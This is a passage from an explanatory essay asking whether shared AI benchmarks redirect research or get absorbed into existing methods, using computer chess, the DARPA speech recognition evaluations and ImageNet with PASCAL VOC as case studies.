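# Do shared benchmarks redirect research fields, or are they absorbed into existing methods?

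## What a benchmark is, and how to tell whether it changed a field

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a shared test on which researchers compare their systems. The idea dates from the late 1950s, but it became the field's normal way of deciding which method is better only after the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted what is now called the common task framework. Competition on benchmarks has accompanied many of the well-known advances since then, but it is much harder to say whether the benchmarks caused any of them. Some seem to have led a whole field to adopt new methods or work on new problems. Researchers solved others with the methods everyone was already using, or the benchmarks made those methods harder to replace. The difference matters to people who write AI safety tests, since many of them hope that other researchers will start working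 on whatever the test measures.

A benchmark consists of a problem (the task), a collection of examples that represents it (the dataset), and a way to turn a system's performance on those examples into a number (the metric). *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds the social condition that a community of researchers has adopted it as a common way to compare methods. Researchers call the system with the best score the "state of the art".

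Suppose a laboratory collects 11,000 small images of handwritten digits, each labeled with the right answer. It publishes 10,000 of them for anyone to train on and keeps back the other 1,000. The metric is accuracy, the share of the held-back images that a system reads correctly. System A reads 920 correctly and scores 92.0%. System B reads 935 correctly and scores 93.5%, so B ranks above A.

B's higher score doesn't quite show that B is better. A score s on n test items has a standard error of roughly √(s(1 − s)/n), or about 0.9 percentage points for A and 0.8 for B. If we treat the two scores as independent, B would need a lead of about 2.3 points before we could rule out luck at the usual 95% level, but its lead is only 1.5. With 10,000 test images, the required lead would fall to about 0.7 points, and B's lead would be large enough. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues,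 2026) uses a more cautious version of this formula, which reduces n so that very large test sets do not dominate the result.

The 1,000 images that the laboratory kept back are a held-out test. Developers cannot see them while building their systems, so nobody can score well by memorising the answers. If the laboratory also publishes a ranking of everyone's results, that ranking is a leaderboard, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) counts as a fourth component. Actual practice has been less strict than this example. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians wanted them kept secret. He finds it puzzling that this mostly worked, since the ranking of systems tended to carry over from one dataset to another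 even where the scores did not. Language models have made things worse because they train on text from the web, which may include the test items or their answers. This is called contamination, and it can place a weaker model first because that model was better prepared for the test.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a digit-reading benchmark from 1998, has been saturated for some time; Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods score about 99.87%. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they studied. They distinguish it from stagnation, in which the leading systems score close together but well below the maximum. Progress on a stagnated benchmark may resume when a new kind of system arrives. The benchmark may also be noisy or faulty, and it is often impossible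 to tell which from the leaderboard alone.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that people say it measures. B's 93.5% is decent evidence of how well it would read more digits from the same source. It is weaker evidence about reading handwriting, and very weak evidence about "vision", because each broader claim needs further assumptions that the score doesn't support. Competition adds another problem, because a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A developer who wants the top place can study the quirks of one set of images and learn little about handwriting.

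### Four outcomes and four checks

A benchmark redirects a field when it causes a lasting change in the methods or problems that researchers work on. A field absorbs a benchmark when researchers master it with existing methods and continue working much as before. They can do this by tuning those methods or by scaling them, which means adding computation, data or parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged.

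Critics of benchmarks worry most about entrenchment, in which the score favours the incumbent method (the approach most of the field uses when the benchmark appears) and rival methods get less attention. The choice of tasks alone can cause this. Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, showed that how methods rank depends heavily on which tasks the comparison includes, and warned that a biased selection could hold back whole classes of model. Incentives also favour the incumbent. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) is a recent example of the complaint that research is judged by small leaderboard gains. Such gains are easier to get from a method that already works.

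Most benchmarks do none of this, because the field ignores them. Their creators publish a dataset and a metric, and perhaps a few groups report a score. By Raji and colleagues' definition, these barely count as benchmarks, since no community adopted them. People write histories of the tests that mattered, so any collection of famous cases will overstate what a typical benchmark does.

Four checks help to tell the outcomes apart:

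1. Did the mix of methods change? If researchers used roughly the same approaches before and after, absorption is the likelier reading.
2. Did the choice of problems change? A benchmark can leave methods alone and still draw people to a question that they had neglected.
3. Did different people enter? Newcomers from another discipline may bring methods that the incumbents would not have tried.
4. Did the change outlast the benchmark? A burst of papers that stops when the leaderboard fills up is a weak sign of redirection.

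Rising scores are not on the list because scores rise under redirection, absorption and entrenchment. The answers also need interpretation. For example, a field can change its mix of methods by dropping every approach except one. That counts as a "yes" on the first check, but it looks much more like entrenchment than redirection.

### Computer chess

This is roughly what happened in computer chess. Everyone worked on the same task, and a community compared programs by their tournament results and ratings. Unlike most modern benchmarks, chess tested programs against opponents rather than on a dataset. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient and its lessons carry over to other organisms. The historian Nathan Ensmenger mostly rejects the comparison in *Is chess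 the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011).

The mathematician Claude Shannon had set out the options in 1950. No computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so a program has to cut the search short. What Shannon called a Type-A program searches by brute force, but only a limited number of moves ahead. A Type-B program follows only a few promising moves, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type-B and expected Type-A programs to be slow and weak. But the procedure he described in detail, the minimax algorithm, was Type-A.

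Minimax chooses a move by working backwards from the positions it could lead to. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores each final position, with high scores good for White. A common scheme counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Suppose White can play move X, after which Black's replies lead to +3 or −5, or move Y, after which they lead to 0 or +1. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so X is worth −5 and Y is worth 0, and White plays Y. The program repeats this at every level of the tree, taking the highest score where White moves and the lowest where Black does.

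Apart from the scores at the bottom of the search tree, minimax requires little knowledge of chess, and a faster computer makes it play better without any new ideas. This appealed strongly to a field short of measurable progress. In the early 1970s, Chess 4.0, a minimax program that skipped branches that could not affect the result, won the Association for Computing Machinery's computer chess championship. Ensmenger writes that researchers then almost completely abandoned the Type-B approaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second.

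John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that the focus on winning had held back the science. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for the journal Science, he compared computer chess to a genetics devoted to breeding racing Drosophila, in which "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Early programs discarded unpromising moves before searching them, but programmers gave this up from about 1969 because the programs sometimes threw away good moves and raw computation did better. Programmers also dropped a method from an early Soviet program, which could recognise that a move was bad because a similar move had failed in a parallel position. Human players also divide the board into regions and analyse them somewhat separately, which chess programs did not do. McCarthy expected harder problems to need all three abilities. He suggested that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would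 play almost as well as usual, while the search programs would be unable to look far ahead.

McCarthy blamed the contests more than the game. In a 1989 draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, he complained that the tournament calendar encouraged people to think one to three years ahead, and that sport and commerce both encouraged them to keep improvements secret. He proposed contests in which programs would answer questions about critical positions, and the winner would be the program that examined the fewest positions to reach its answers. In 1997 he suggested tournaments with severe limits on computation. Both proposals keep the task and change the metric, which fits Ensmenger's view that the problem was less chess itself than what it had become under minimax.

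Chess gives an odd result on the four checks. The range of methods narrowed. The problem also changed, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued in 1958 that a chess program was valuable as a simulation of human thought, and tournament programmers dropped that aim. New people entered the field when cheap microcomputers brought in thousands of hobbyists, and one program, Microchess, sold more than 50,000 copies. But the newcomers mostly tinkered with minimax, which was easy to modify and hard to break. Ensmenger finds that what lasted was little new theory and techniques of limited use elsewhere. He is more convincing about computer chess than in his larger claim that minimax came to dominate AI research, since he himself mentions expert systems and statistical inference, which used quite different methods.

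McCarthy predicted in 1989 that somebody would eventually wipe out the competition with a radically new idea. Nearly thirty years later, AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, did so using a general method for playing games that had no human chess strategy built in. It started from random play and the basic rules and learned by playing against itself. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, reports that it won 28 games against Stockfish, a top traditional program, drew 72 and lost none, while calculating far fewer positions per second.

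### The counterfactual problem

So far this account has treated the tournaments as the cause, but Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, offers a different explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that deep search won at chess because computation kept getting cheaper, and over the long run methods that can use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. On this view, the researchers who wanted programs to understand chess lost because they had backed the wrong approach, not because anyone crowded them out. Sutton makes similar arguments about Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

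If he is right, a benchmark may only reveal a shift that was coming anyway. New data raises the same difficulty as cheap computation, because a benchmark often comes with a large training set that might have changed the field on its own. Nobody can rerun history without the benchmark to find out. Hardt concedes something close to this when he calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

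*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, cites Koch and Peterson's observation that several older families of machine learning methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded rapidly after the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that suited deep learning and on which researchers could reliably raise scores by scaling. But Sutton's account predicts the same decline even without benchmarks, so the decline alone does not favor either account.

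If a shift was under way before a benchmark appeared, the benchmark did not start it. If neighbouring fields with the same computers but no shared benchmark made the same change at the same time, the benchmark probably mattered little. Rough examples of fields without a shared benchmark are recommender systems and reinforcement learning, where, according to Dehghani and colleagues, researchers have had more freedom to choose their own tasks. It also helps to know whether the winning method had been available for years before the benchmark, and why people said they switched to it. This evidence is not experimental, and it can usually support only a judgement about whether a benchmark brought a change forward, and by roughly how much.

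Even that is difficult for chess. AlphaZero used an enormous amount of computation to teach itself, playing more games in a few hours than are recorded in human chess history, as Sutton would expect. It also searched far less during play than its rivals, which is the kind of efficiency McCarthy said could be found. We can't tell from the record whether tournaments with a cap on computation would have led anyone to it sooner, when computers were much slower.

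## Speech recognition: the DARPA evaluations from 1987

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, argued in a published letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" that getting computers to transcribe speech was a waste of money. Furui (2015), in an article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?* after the letter, summarises the argument. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because they guess much of what they hear. A general-purpose recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and nobody knew how to build that. Pierce added that the research produced no clear knowledge even when it failed, and he called it an experience rather than an experiment.

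Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work for several years. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that Pierce's criticism also largely ended funding for computational work on language from 1970 to 1986. But in the 1970s DARPA paid for a five-year program that included Hearsay-II, a recogniser that combined several sources of expert knowledge (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*). Funding had also returned shortly before the first formal contest, since DARPA held a workshop for its new speech projects in February 1986.

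### The common task framework

The new money came with a way to tell whether the research was working. Under the common task framework, the sponsor chooses a task and gives every laboratory the same recordings and transcripts for building a system. It then hands out recordings that the developers have not seen, and a referee sets the rules for scoring the results. Entrants must disclose their methods, which addresses Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything from the projects. Koch and Peterson add that the winner was supposed to get the grant.

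Accounts differ on who invented this framework. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager, with proposing it in 1985, and Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, with organising the first contest in 1987. Raji and colleagues, following several linguists, credit Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM with developing and naming the framework. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Wayne with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation.

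The organiser's foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March, identifies Commander Sears as the program manager, so Sears was in charge at the first test. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards wrote up the rules and has a good claim to their detailed design. His *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) traces them to a DARPA planning draft of December 1985, discussions with the laboratories in 1986, and his own earlier article on assessing recognisers. It is less clear how much Wayne had done by then, or what Jelinek contributed to the framework. Jelinek's influence on the winning method is easier to document, because the winning team cited the statistical approach that he and two colleagues had published in 1983.

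A contest also needs a score, and speech researchers settled on the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the correct transcript, called the reference. S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words) and I the number of insertions (extra words). Before counting these errors, a scoring program lines up the system's transcript with the reference in the way that gives the fewest errors.

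Suppose a speaker says "show me all the ships in the gulf by noon", which has ten words, and the recogniser returns "show me all ships in the golf by noon today". It has dropped one "the", replaced "gulf" with "golf" and added "today". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1)/10, or 30%. A recogniser that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%. The measure is crude, since dropping "the" counts as much as replacing "gulf" with "golf".

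In 1987 the laboratories had not yet agreed on this formula. Pallett required them to report the share of reference words they got right, which is 80% in the example and ignores "today". He encouraged but did not require them to report insertions. BBN, a research company in Massachusetts and one of the two entrants, divided the errors by reference words plus insertions, which gives 3/11, or about 27%. Each laboratory could also use its own scoring software. We should therefore not read much into small differences between the figures published that year.

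### Rules and hidden Markov models

The other entrant was Carnegie Mellon University, whose recogniser relied heavily on expert knowledge of speech. It first divided the sound into segments and gave each one possible phonetic labels, such as a particular vowel or consonant. A simpler program located the vowel at the centre of each syllable, to limit where words could begin and end. A matching program then compared the labels with a dictionary of pronunciations, which the team had expanded using more than 150 rules. One rule added pronunciations in which the "ee" sound is shortened to a "y", as people often do in "Columbia". The matcher also penalised implausible durations, such as an "s" of less than about 50 milliseconds. Finally, a parser joined the candidate words into a sentence.

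An early mistake was hard to undo. The team reported that missing a syllable boundary could be catastrophic, because the system might then lose one or more words. Calling the system "rule-based" is slightly misleading, because several of its parsers used statistics on how often one category of word follows two others, and the matcher combined probabilities as well as rules.

BBN's recogniser, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of an imaginary machine that moves through a series of states and emits a sound at each step. We can observe only the sounds, so we have to work out which sequences of states could have produced them.

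Take a toy model of the word "say", with one state for the "s" and one for the vowel. At each step the model stays where it is or moves on, with probability 0.5 each. In the first state it emits a hiss with probability 0.9 and a tone with probability 0.1. In the second it emits a hiss with probability 0.2 and a tone with probability 0.8. Suppose the recording is hiss, tone, tone. If the model has to start in the first state and end in the second, there are two possibilities:

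- It moved after the first sound: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.144.
- It moved after the second sound: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.018.

The total probability for "say" is 0.162. "Ace" has the same two states in the opposite order, and the same calculation gives 0.0045, so the recording is 36 times as probable if the word is "say". The recogniser then multiplies each result by the probability of that word at that point in the sentence, so it chooses "ace" only if "ace" is more than 36 times as likely as "say" there.

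BYBLOS did this on a larger scale. Every 10 milliseconds it computed 14 numbers describing the sound and replaced them with the closest of 256 stored templates. Each state had a probability for each template, and a training algorithm adjusted these probabilities to fit recordings with known transcripts. The team still needed a pronunciation dictionary but didn't have to write a rule for how long an "s" lasts. More recorded speech improved the estimates without any new theory of phonetics.

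### The contests of 1987 and 1988

The March 1987 test used spoken queries of the kind a naval officer might put to a database, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Pallett and the participants first planned to use 1,200 test sentences for each type of system, but cut this to 100, totalling about 830 words, partly because processing took so long. Three people also visited each laboratory to read sentences aloud. In half an hour, the systems recognised only three to five of a visitor's sentences.

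According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system, which surprised everyone involved. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the hidden Markov model won decisively. Koch and Peterson give no scores for either contest. Their sources included John Makhoul, who helped build the winning system.

The 1987 result was weak evidence on its own. If both systems got about 90% of 830 words right, a lead of less than about 2.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the real threshold is higher because errors within a sentence are not independent. The comparison was also uneven because Carnegie Mellon was trying to recognise any speaker, while BBN trained its models on each speaker's voice, which makes recognition easier. Pallett prepared separate recordings for the two kinds of system, so the laboratories may not have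 transcribed the same speech.

The test was not fully held out either, making it an early case of contamination. BBN had written the 2,200 sentences from which the organisers drew the test, and both laboratories had the whole list. Pallett, the referee, noted that some of the grammars, which limit the words that can come next, had been fitted to these sentences, including the ones in the test.

The surviving figures come mostly from the builders' own experiments. On a 324-word electronic mail task, Carnegie Mellon's word matcher ranked the correct word first 32% of the time. This rose to 60% when human experts labeled the sounds from a visual display, so much of the error came from the automatic labeling. BBN reported 90% word accuracy on a 350-word naval task without a grammar and 98% to 99% with one, after training its system on 15 minutes of speech from each speaker. The two sets of figures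 are not comparable, because Carnegie Mellon's measure isolated word guesses from a system meant for any speaker.

In April 1988, *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reported BBN's results on the full vocabulary. With one of three artificial grammars, the word error rate was 1.4%, averaged over eight speakers who had each supplied 28 minutes of training speech. BBN's final report to DARPA, *Multiple Knowledge Sources for Speech Recognition*, claims the highest accuracy to date on the government's 1,000-word test. This is BBN's own assessment, but it fits Koch and Peterson's account of a clear BBN victory in 1988.

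Carnegie Mellon switched to hidden Markov models for its next important recogniser, Sphinx, which could handle speakers it had not trained on. A successor had the best accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. The switch is good evidence of redirection, because the laboratory most invested in the rival approach adopted the winning one. But its researchers developed the first Sphinx in 1987, so they must have started before the decisive defeat of 1988.

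The wider field was also moving towards statistical methods. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering". MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was already presenting recognisers based on them at the March 1987 workshop. Faster computers and more plentiful recordings also favoured the statistical approach. The two contests probably hastened this change by a few years rather than causing it alone, because researchers who distrusted statistics now had to explain why the statistical system kept getting more words right.

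### The case for raising error rates

The same evaluations then made hidden Markov models hard to replace. Raji and colleagues describe how researchers went from getting results twice a year to evaluating their systems every hour. Frequent evaluation helps researchers improve a system that already works, because they can try a small change and keep it if the error rate falls. It helps much less with an idea that needs several years of work before it can compete.

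Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, used this to argue against judging research by the error rate. After years of tuning, the leading method is at a local minimum, where small changes make it worse even if something much better exists further away. Almost any sufficiently new approach will therefore raise the error rate at first. If researchers pursue only what lowers it, they will drop the new approach before finding out how good it could become. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) made the best-known version of the argument in a journal paper of the same title.

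Suppose the standard system has an error rate of 10%, while a new one starts at 15% but would reach 6% after five years of comparable work. An annual contest shows only that the new system is losing, so a sensible student works on the old one, and the new one never gets those five years of work. Bourlard said that some real improvements had come from work that first raised the error rate, in one case to 130%.

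Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud in quiet conditions. That gap left room for better methods, but it doesn't show that the evaluations were suppressing the ideas that would close it.

Bourlard and Morgan's own candidate was the hybrid recogniser, which they worked on from about 1990. It kept the hidden Markov model but used a neural network to estimate the probability of each state from a short stretch of audio. The Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state, so the recogniser divides the network's estimate by how common that state is. If the network gives state A a probability of 0.30 and state B 0.20, but A makes up 10% of speech and B only 2%, the scaled scores are 3 and 10. The audio therefore fits B better, even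 though A is more probable given the audio.

The hybrid remained a minority approach for about two decades, although DARPA's evaluations did not shut it out. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, described a hybrid system for transcribing broadcast news and appeared in the proceedings of a DARPA workshop. Its title is a fairly obvious reply to the 1996 paper, and its publication by a DARPA workshop counts against the strongest reading of that paper, that the evaluations excluded such approaches.

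The networks took over between about 2009 and 2012. *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, 2009) tested networks with many layers on TIMIT, a small set of recordings for testing the recognition of individual speech sounds. The error rate was 23.0%, lower than that of the established methods in the comparison. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. On a test of telephone conversations, a standard recogniser trained on 309 hours of speech had a word error rate of 27.4%. Replacing its model of the sounds with a deep network trained on the same speech cut this to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. The gain was smaller on broadcast news, where the error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5% with 50 hours of training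 speech.

This history fits the 1996 argument only in part. The winning design was close to the one Bourlard and Morgan had advocated, which most of the field had left alone for twenty years. But in 2009 deep networks won on the existing benchmarks almost as soon as researchers could train them, without a long period of worse scores. The metric that had helped keep the old method in place then helped to displace it. Koch and Peterson report Makhoul's explanation that interest in neural networks had faded in the late 1990s because they were slow and difficult to train. Cheap graphics processors removed much of that difficulty from about 2007, and also made possible AlexNet, which won the main image recognition contest in 2012.

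I think computing power explains the timing better than the evaluations do. Networks as large as those that won in 2011 would have been impractical in 1996, whatever the field had rewarded. The evaluations may still have delayed that success by some years by limiting how many people worked on hybrids, but we can't tell from the record how long the delay was.

A later case is closer to what Bourlard had in mind, since his 1995 list of neglected ideas included merging the model of sounds with the model of language. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, 2015) did this with a single network, without hidden Markov models. On Google voice searches, its word error rate was 14.1%, or 10.3% with a separate language model, compared with 8.0% for the best conventional system. The new approach raised the error rate, as Bourlard had predicted, but researchers kept working on it.

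## Image recognition: ImageNet and PASCAL VOC

Computer vision allows a closer comparison than speech recognition does, because two similar benchmarks, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, ran side by side from 2010 to 2012. Both tested how well programs could name the objects in photographs, and both had a yearly contest with a held-out test. Much the same hand-designed methods led both contests at first. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and by 2014 almost every team there was using one.

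### PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC began in 2005 as a project of a European research network. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2009) described it as the accepted benchmark for object detection, the task of finding each object in a picture and drawing a box around it. The benchmark covered 20 classes, such as cats, buses and dining tables, and had 21,738 images by 2012. Trained annotators drew a box around every object in these classes.

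A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the program's box and the annotator's box was more than half of the area they covered together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 30 pixels, they share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, an overlap of 54%, so the detection counts. An offset of 40 pixels reduces the overlap to 43%, which is too low.

The program also gave each box a confidence score, and the organisers ranked the boxes from most to least confident. Suppose the test images contain four cars. The program's first two boxes are right, the third is wrong, the fourth is right, and it never finds the last car. Precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct. It is 1 when the program finds each of the first two cars, and 0.75 when it finds the third car with its fourth box. The missed car counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1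 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69%. Researchers used the average over all 20 classes, called the mean average precision, as the headline score.

The leading programs learned from features, which were measurements researchers had designed to help recognise objects, rather than directly from pixels. The two most popular, SIFT and HOG, divide a patch of the image into blocks and record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction, which captures edges and outlines. To decide whether a picture contained a bus, a typical program sorted the picture's SIFT measurements into a vocabulary of "visual words" and counted how often each word appeared. It then passed the counts to a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes.

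For detection, the usual choice was the deformable part model. It looked for an object, such as a bicycle, using a coarse HOG template of the whole object and finer templates of its parts, which could shift relative to the whole. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues), a retrospective by the organisers, reports that teams led by Pedro Felzenszwalb, who developed the model, were joint winners in 2008 and 2009. The teams also released their code, and many later entrants built on it.

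After that, detection scores rose slowly. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, attribute the small gains between 2010 and 2012 to combinations of existing systems and minor variants of successful methods. Scores for segmentation, in which the program labels every pixel, improved more steadily. But the segmentation contest had twelve entries in 2009, and only three organisations took part in 2012. Everingham and colleagues suggest that existing methods had become so good that newcomers with original methods could hardly compete. They also warn, as Bourlard had, against discarding new ideas because of their early scores. The fall in participation is some evidence of entrenchment, although teams may have stayed away for other reasons.

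### Fourteen million labeled images

Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, thought her field was paying too much attention to algorithms and too little to data. Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the most popular dataset at the time had only twenty kinds of object. By one estimate, a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 kinds.

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". For each category, her team collected candidate pictures from search engines, using synonyms, broader terms and translations into languages such as Chinese and Italian. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check the pictures, so they turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's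 marketplace for small online jobs. About 50,000 workers from 167 countries finished the checking in roughly two years.

Each worker saw the definition of one category and a set of candidate images, and picked the images that contained an object in that category. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed depended on the category, because people agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats. By 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the contest organisers' own account, reports that 99.7% of the images in a sample reviewed by independent checkers contained the object named in the label. PASCAL VOC's organisers had also tried Mechanical Turk, but the boxes that workers drew were not good enough. ImageNet's yes-or-no question was easier, which helps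 to explain how it became so much larger.

ImageNet impressed few people at first. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts from her memoir. The main vision conference of 2009 accepted the ImageNet paper only as a poster. Li started the contest partly to attract interest in the dataset.

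The contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a system during development, and 100,000 or more test images. The metric was the top-5 error. A program makes five guesses for each test image and is wrong only if none of them matches the label:

top-5 error = (images whose label is not among the five guesses) / (all test images)

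If a program's five guesses miss the label for 16,400 images out of 100,000, its error is 16.4%. The test allows five guesses because each image has only one label but may show several things. A program that names the sofa in a picture labeled "whippet" can still name the whippet with another guess. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the entries ranked in the same order by top-1 error, which counts only the first guess.

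| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | Convolutional neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | Convolutional neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Convolutional neural network |

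Eleven teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2010, but only four entered in 2011. The 2011 winner was the previous year's runner-up, using a refined version of its earlier method. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, began to wonder whether it had failed.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012. Their lead of 9.8 points was far too large to be luck, since with 100,000 test images the 99.9% confidence interval for each score extends less than half a point either way. Li and Krishna mistakenly write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41% higher than the runner-up's. A version trained on additional ImageNet pictures made 41% fewer errors than the runner-up (15.3% compared with 26.2%), but its accuracy was 84.7% compared with 73.8%.

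AlexNet took in the raw colour values of the pixels and learned its own features. A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the numbers in the filter and adds up the results. For example, if a filter with two numbers, −1 and +1, slides across a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 200 and 200, the outputs are 0, 190 and 0. The 190 marks the edge in the middle. AlexNet replaced negative outputs with zero and passed the results to the next layer, whose filters could combine edges into corners or textures, and so on through eight layers. The numbers in the filters started out random, and after each batch of training images an algorithm called backpropagation adjusted every number slightly to make the right labels more probable.

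Hinton and two colleagues had popularised backpropagation in 1986, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's, with a few additions such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. The biggest difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with 60,000 in a network that LeCun described in 1998.

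A network that large needs many examples, because with too few it can memorise them and learn little that applies to new pictures. PASCAL VOC had 11,540 images for training and validation in 2012, which is about 5,200 parameters per image, compared with about 47 for ImageNet's training set. Girshick and colleagues state that the labeled data for detection was too scarce to train a large convolutional network.

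It also needs a great deal of arithmetic, most of which a computer can do in parallel. Graphics processors, which Nvidia had designed for video games, do this well, and from 2006 Nvidia's CUDA software let programmers use them for other work. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet on two of these processors. According to Understanding AI, this was hundreds of times faster than using an ordinary processor. At 200 times the speed, for example, a week of training would have taken almost four years on an ordinary processor.

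### The switch to neural networks

The 2013 contest had 24 teams, more than the previous three combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams did. The contest's entrants switched within a year, but the wider field took longer. Li and Krishna's claim that almost every AI paper was about neural networks within a year is an exaggeration, since Koch and Peterson date the rapid decline of older methods to around 2014.

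At the contest's 2012 workshop, researchers argued over whether AlexNet's success at naming objects would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC. Girshick and colleagues answered with R-CNN, which used an existing method to pick out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object. A network much like AlexNet then turned each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, and support vector machines used these to decide whether the region showed a cat, a bus or another class. Because data was scarce, they trained the network on ImageNet first and then on PASCAL VOC. The second stage alone raised the detection score by 8 points.

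On the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN had a mean average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for the deformable part model and 40.4% for the best system on the leaderboard. Comparing R-CNN with an older system that chose regions the same way isolates the effect of the features. The older system scored 35.1% with hand-designed features, while R-CNN scored 50.2% without its final step of adjusting the boxes, so learned features added about 15 points. This was several times what the field had gained in the preceding years, and it came after the last PASCAL VOC contest, on a test that researchers had built up around the older methods.

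### Whether ImageNet caused the shift

Li and Krishna credit ImageNet with causing the shift to neural networks. Another possible explanation is that neural networks were about to overtake other methods anyway, and ImageNet was where people happened to notice.

There is considerable evidence that deep networks were advancing independently of ImageNet. Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old when AlexNet appeared in 2012, and by one account LeCun's system at one point read over 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. Deep networks were already displacing older methods in speech recognition between 2009 and 2012. They had also won contests in vision, including a 2011 competition to recognise German traffic signs. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won it using convolutional networks trained on graphics processors, essentially the same combination of method and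 hardware that AlexNet used a year later.

But those wins did not lead the field to adopt neural networks. Traffic signs and digits have standard shapes, so researchers could reasonably doubt that a method that recognized them would also work on 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs. LeCun and others had tried neural networks on larger and more complex images in the 1990s, with poor results.

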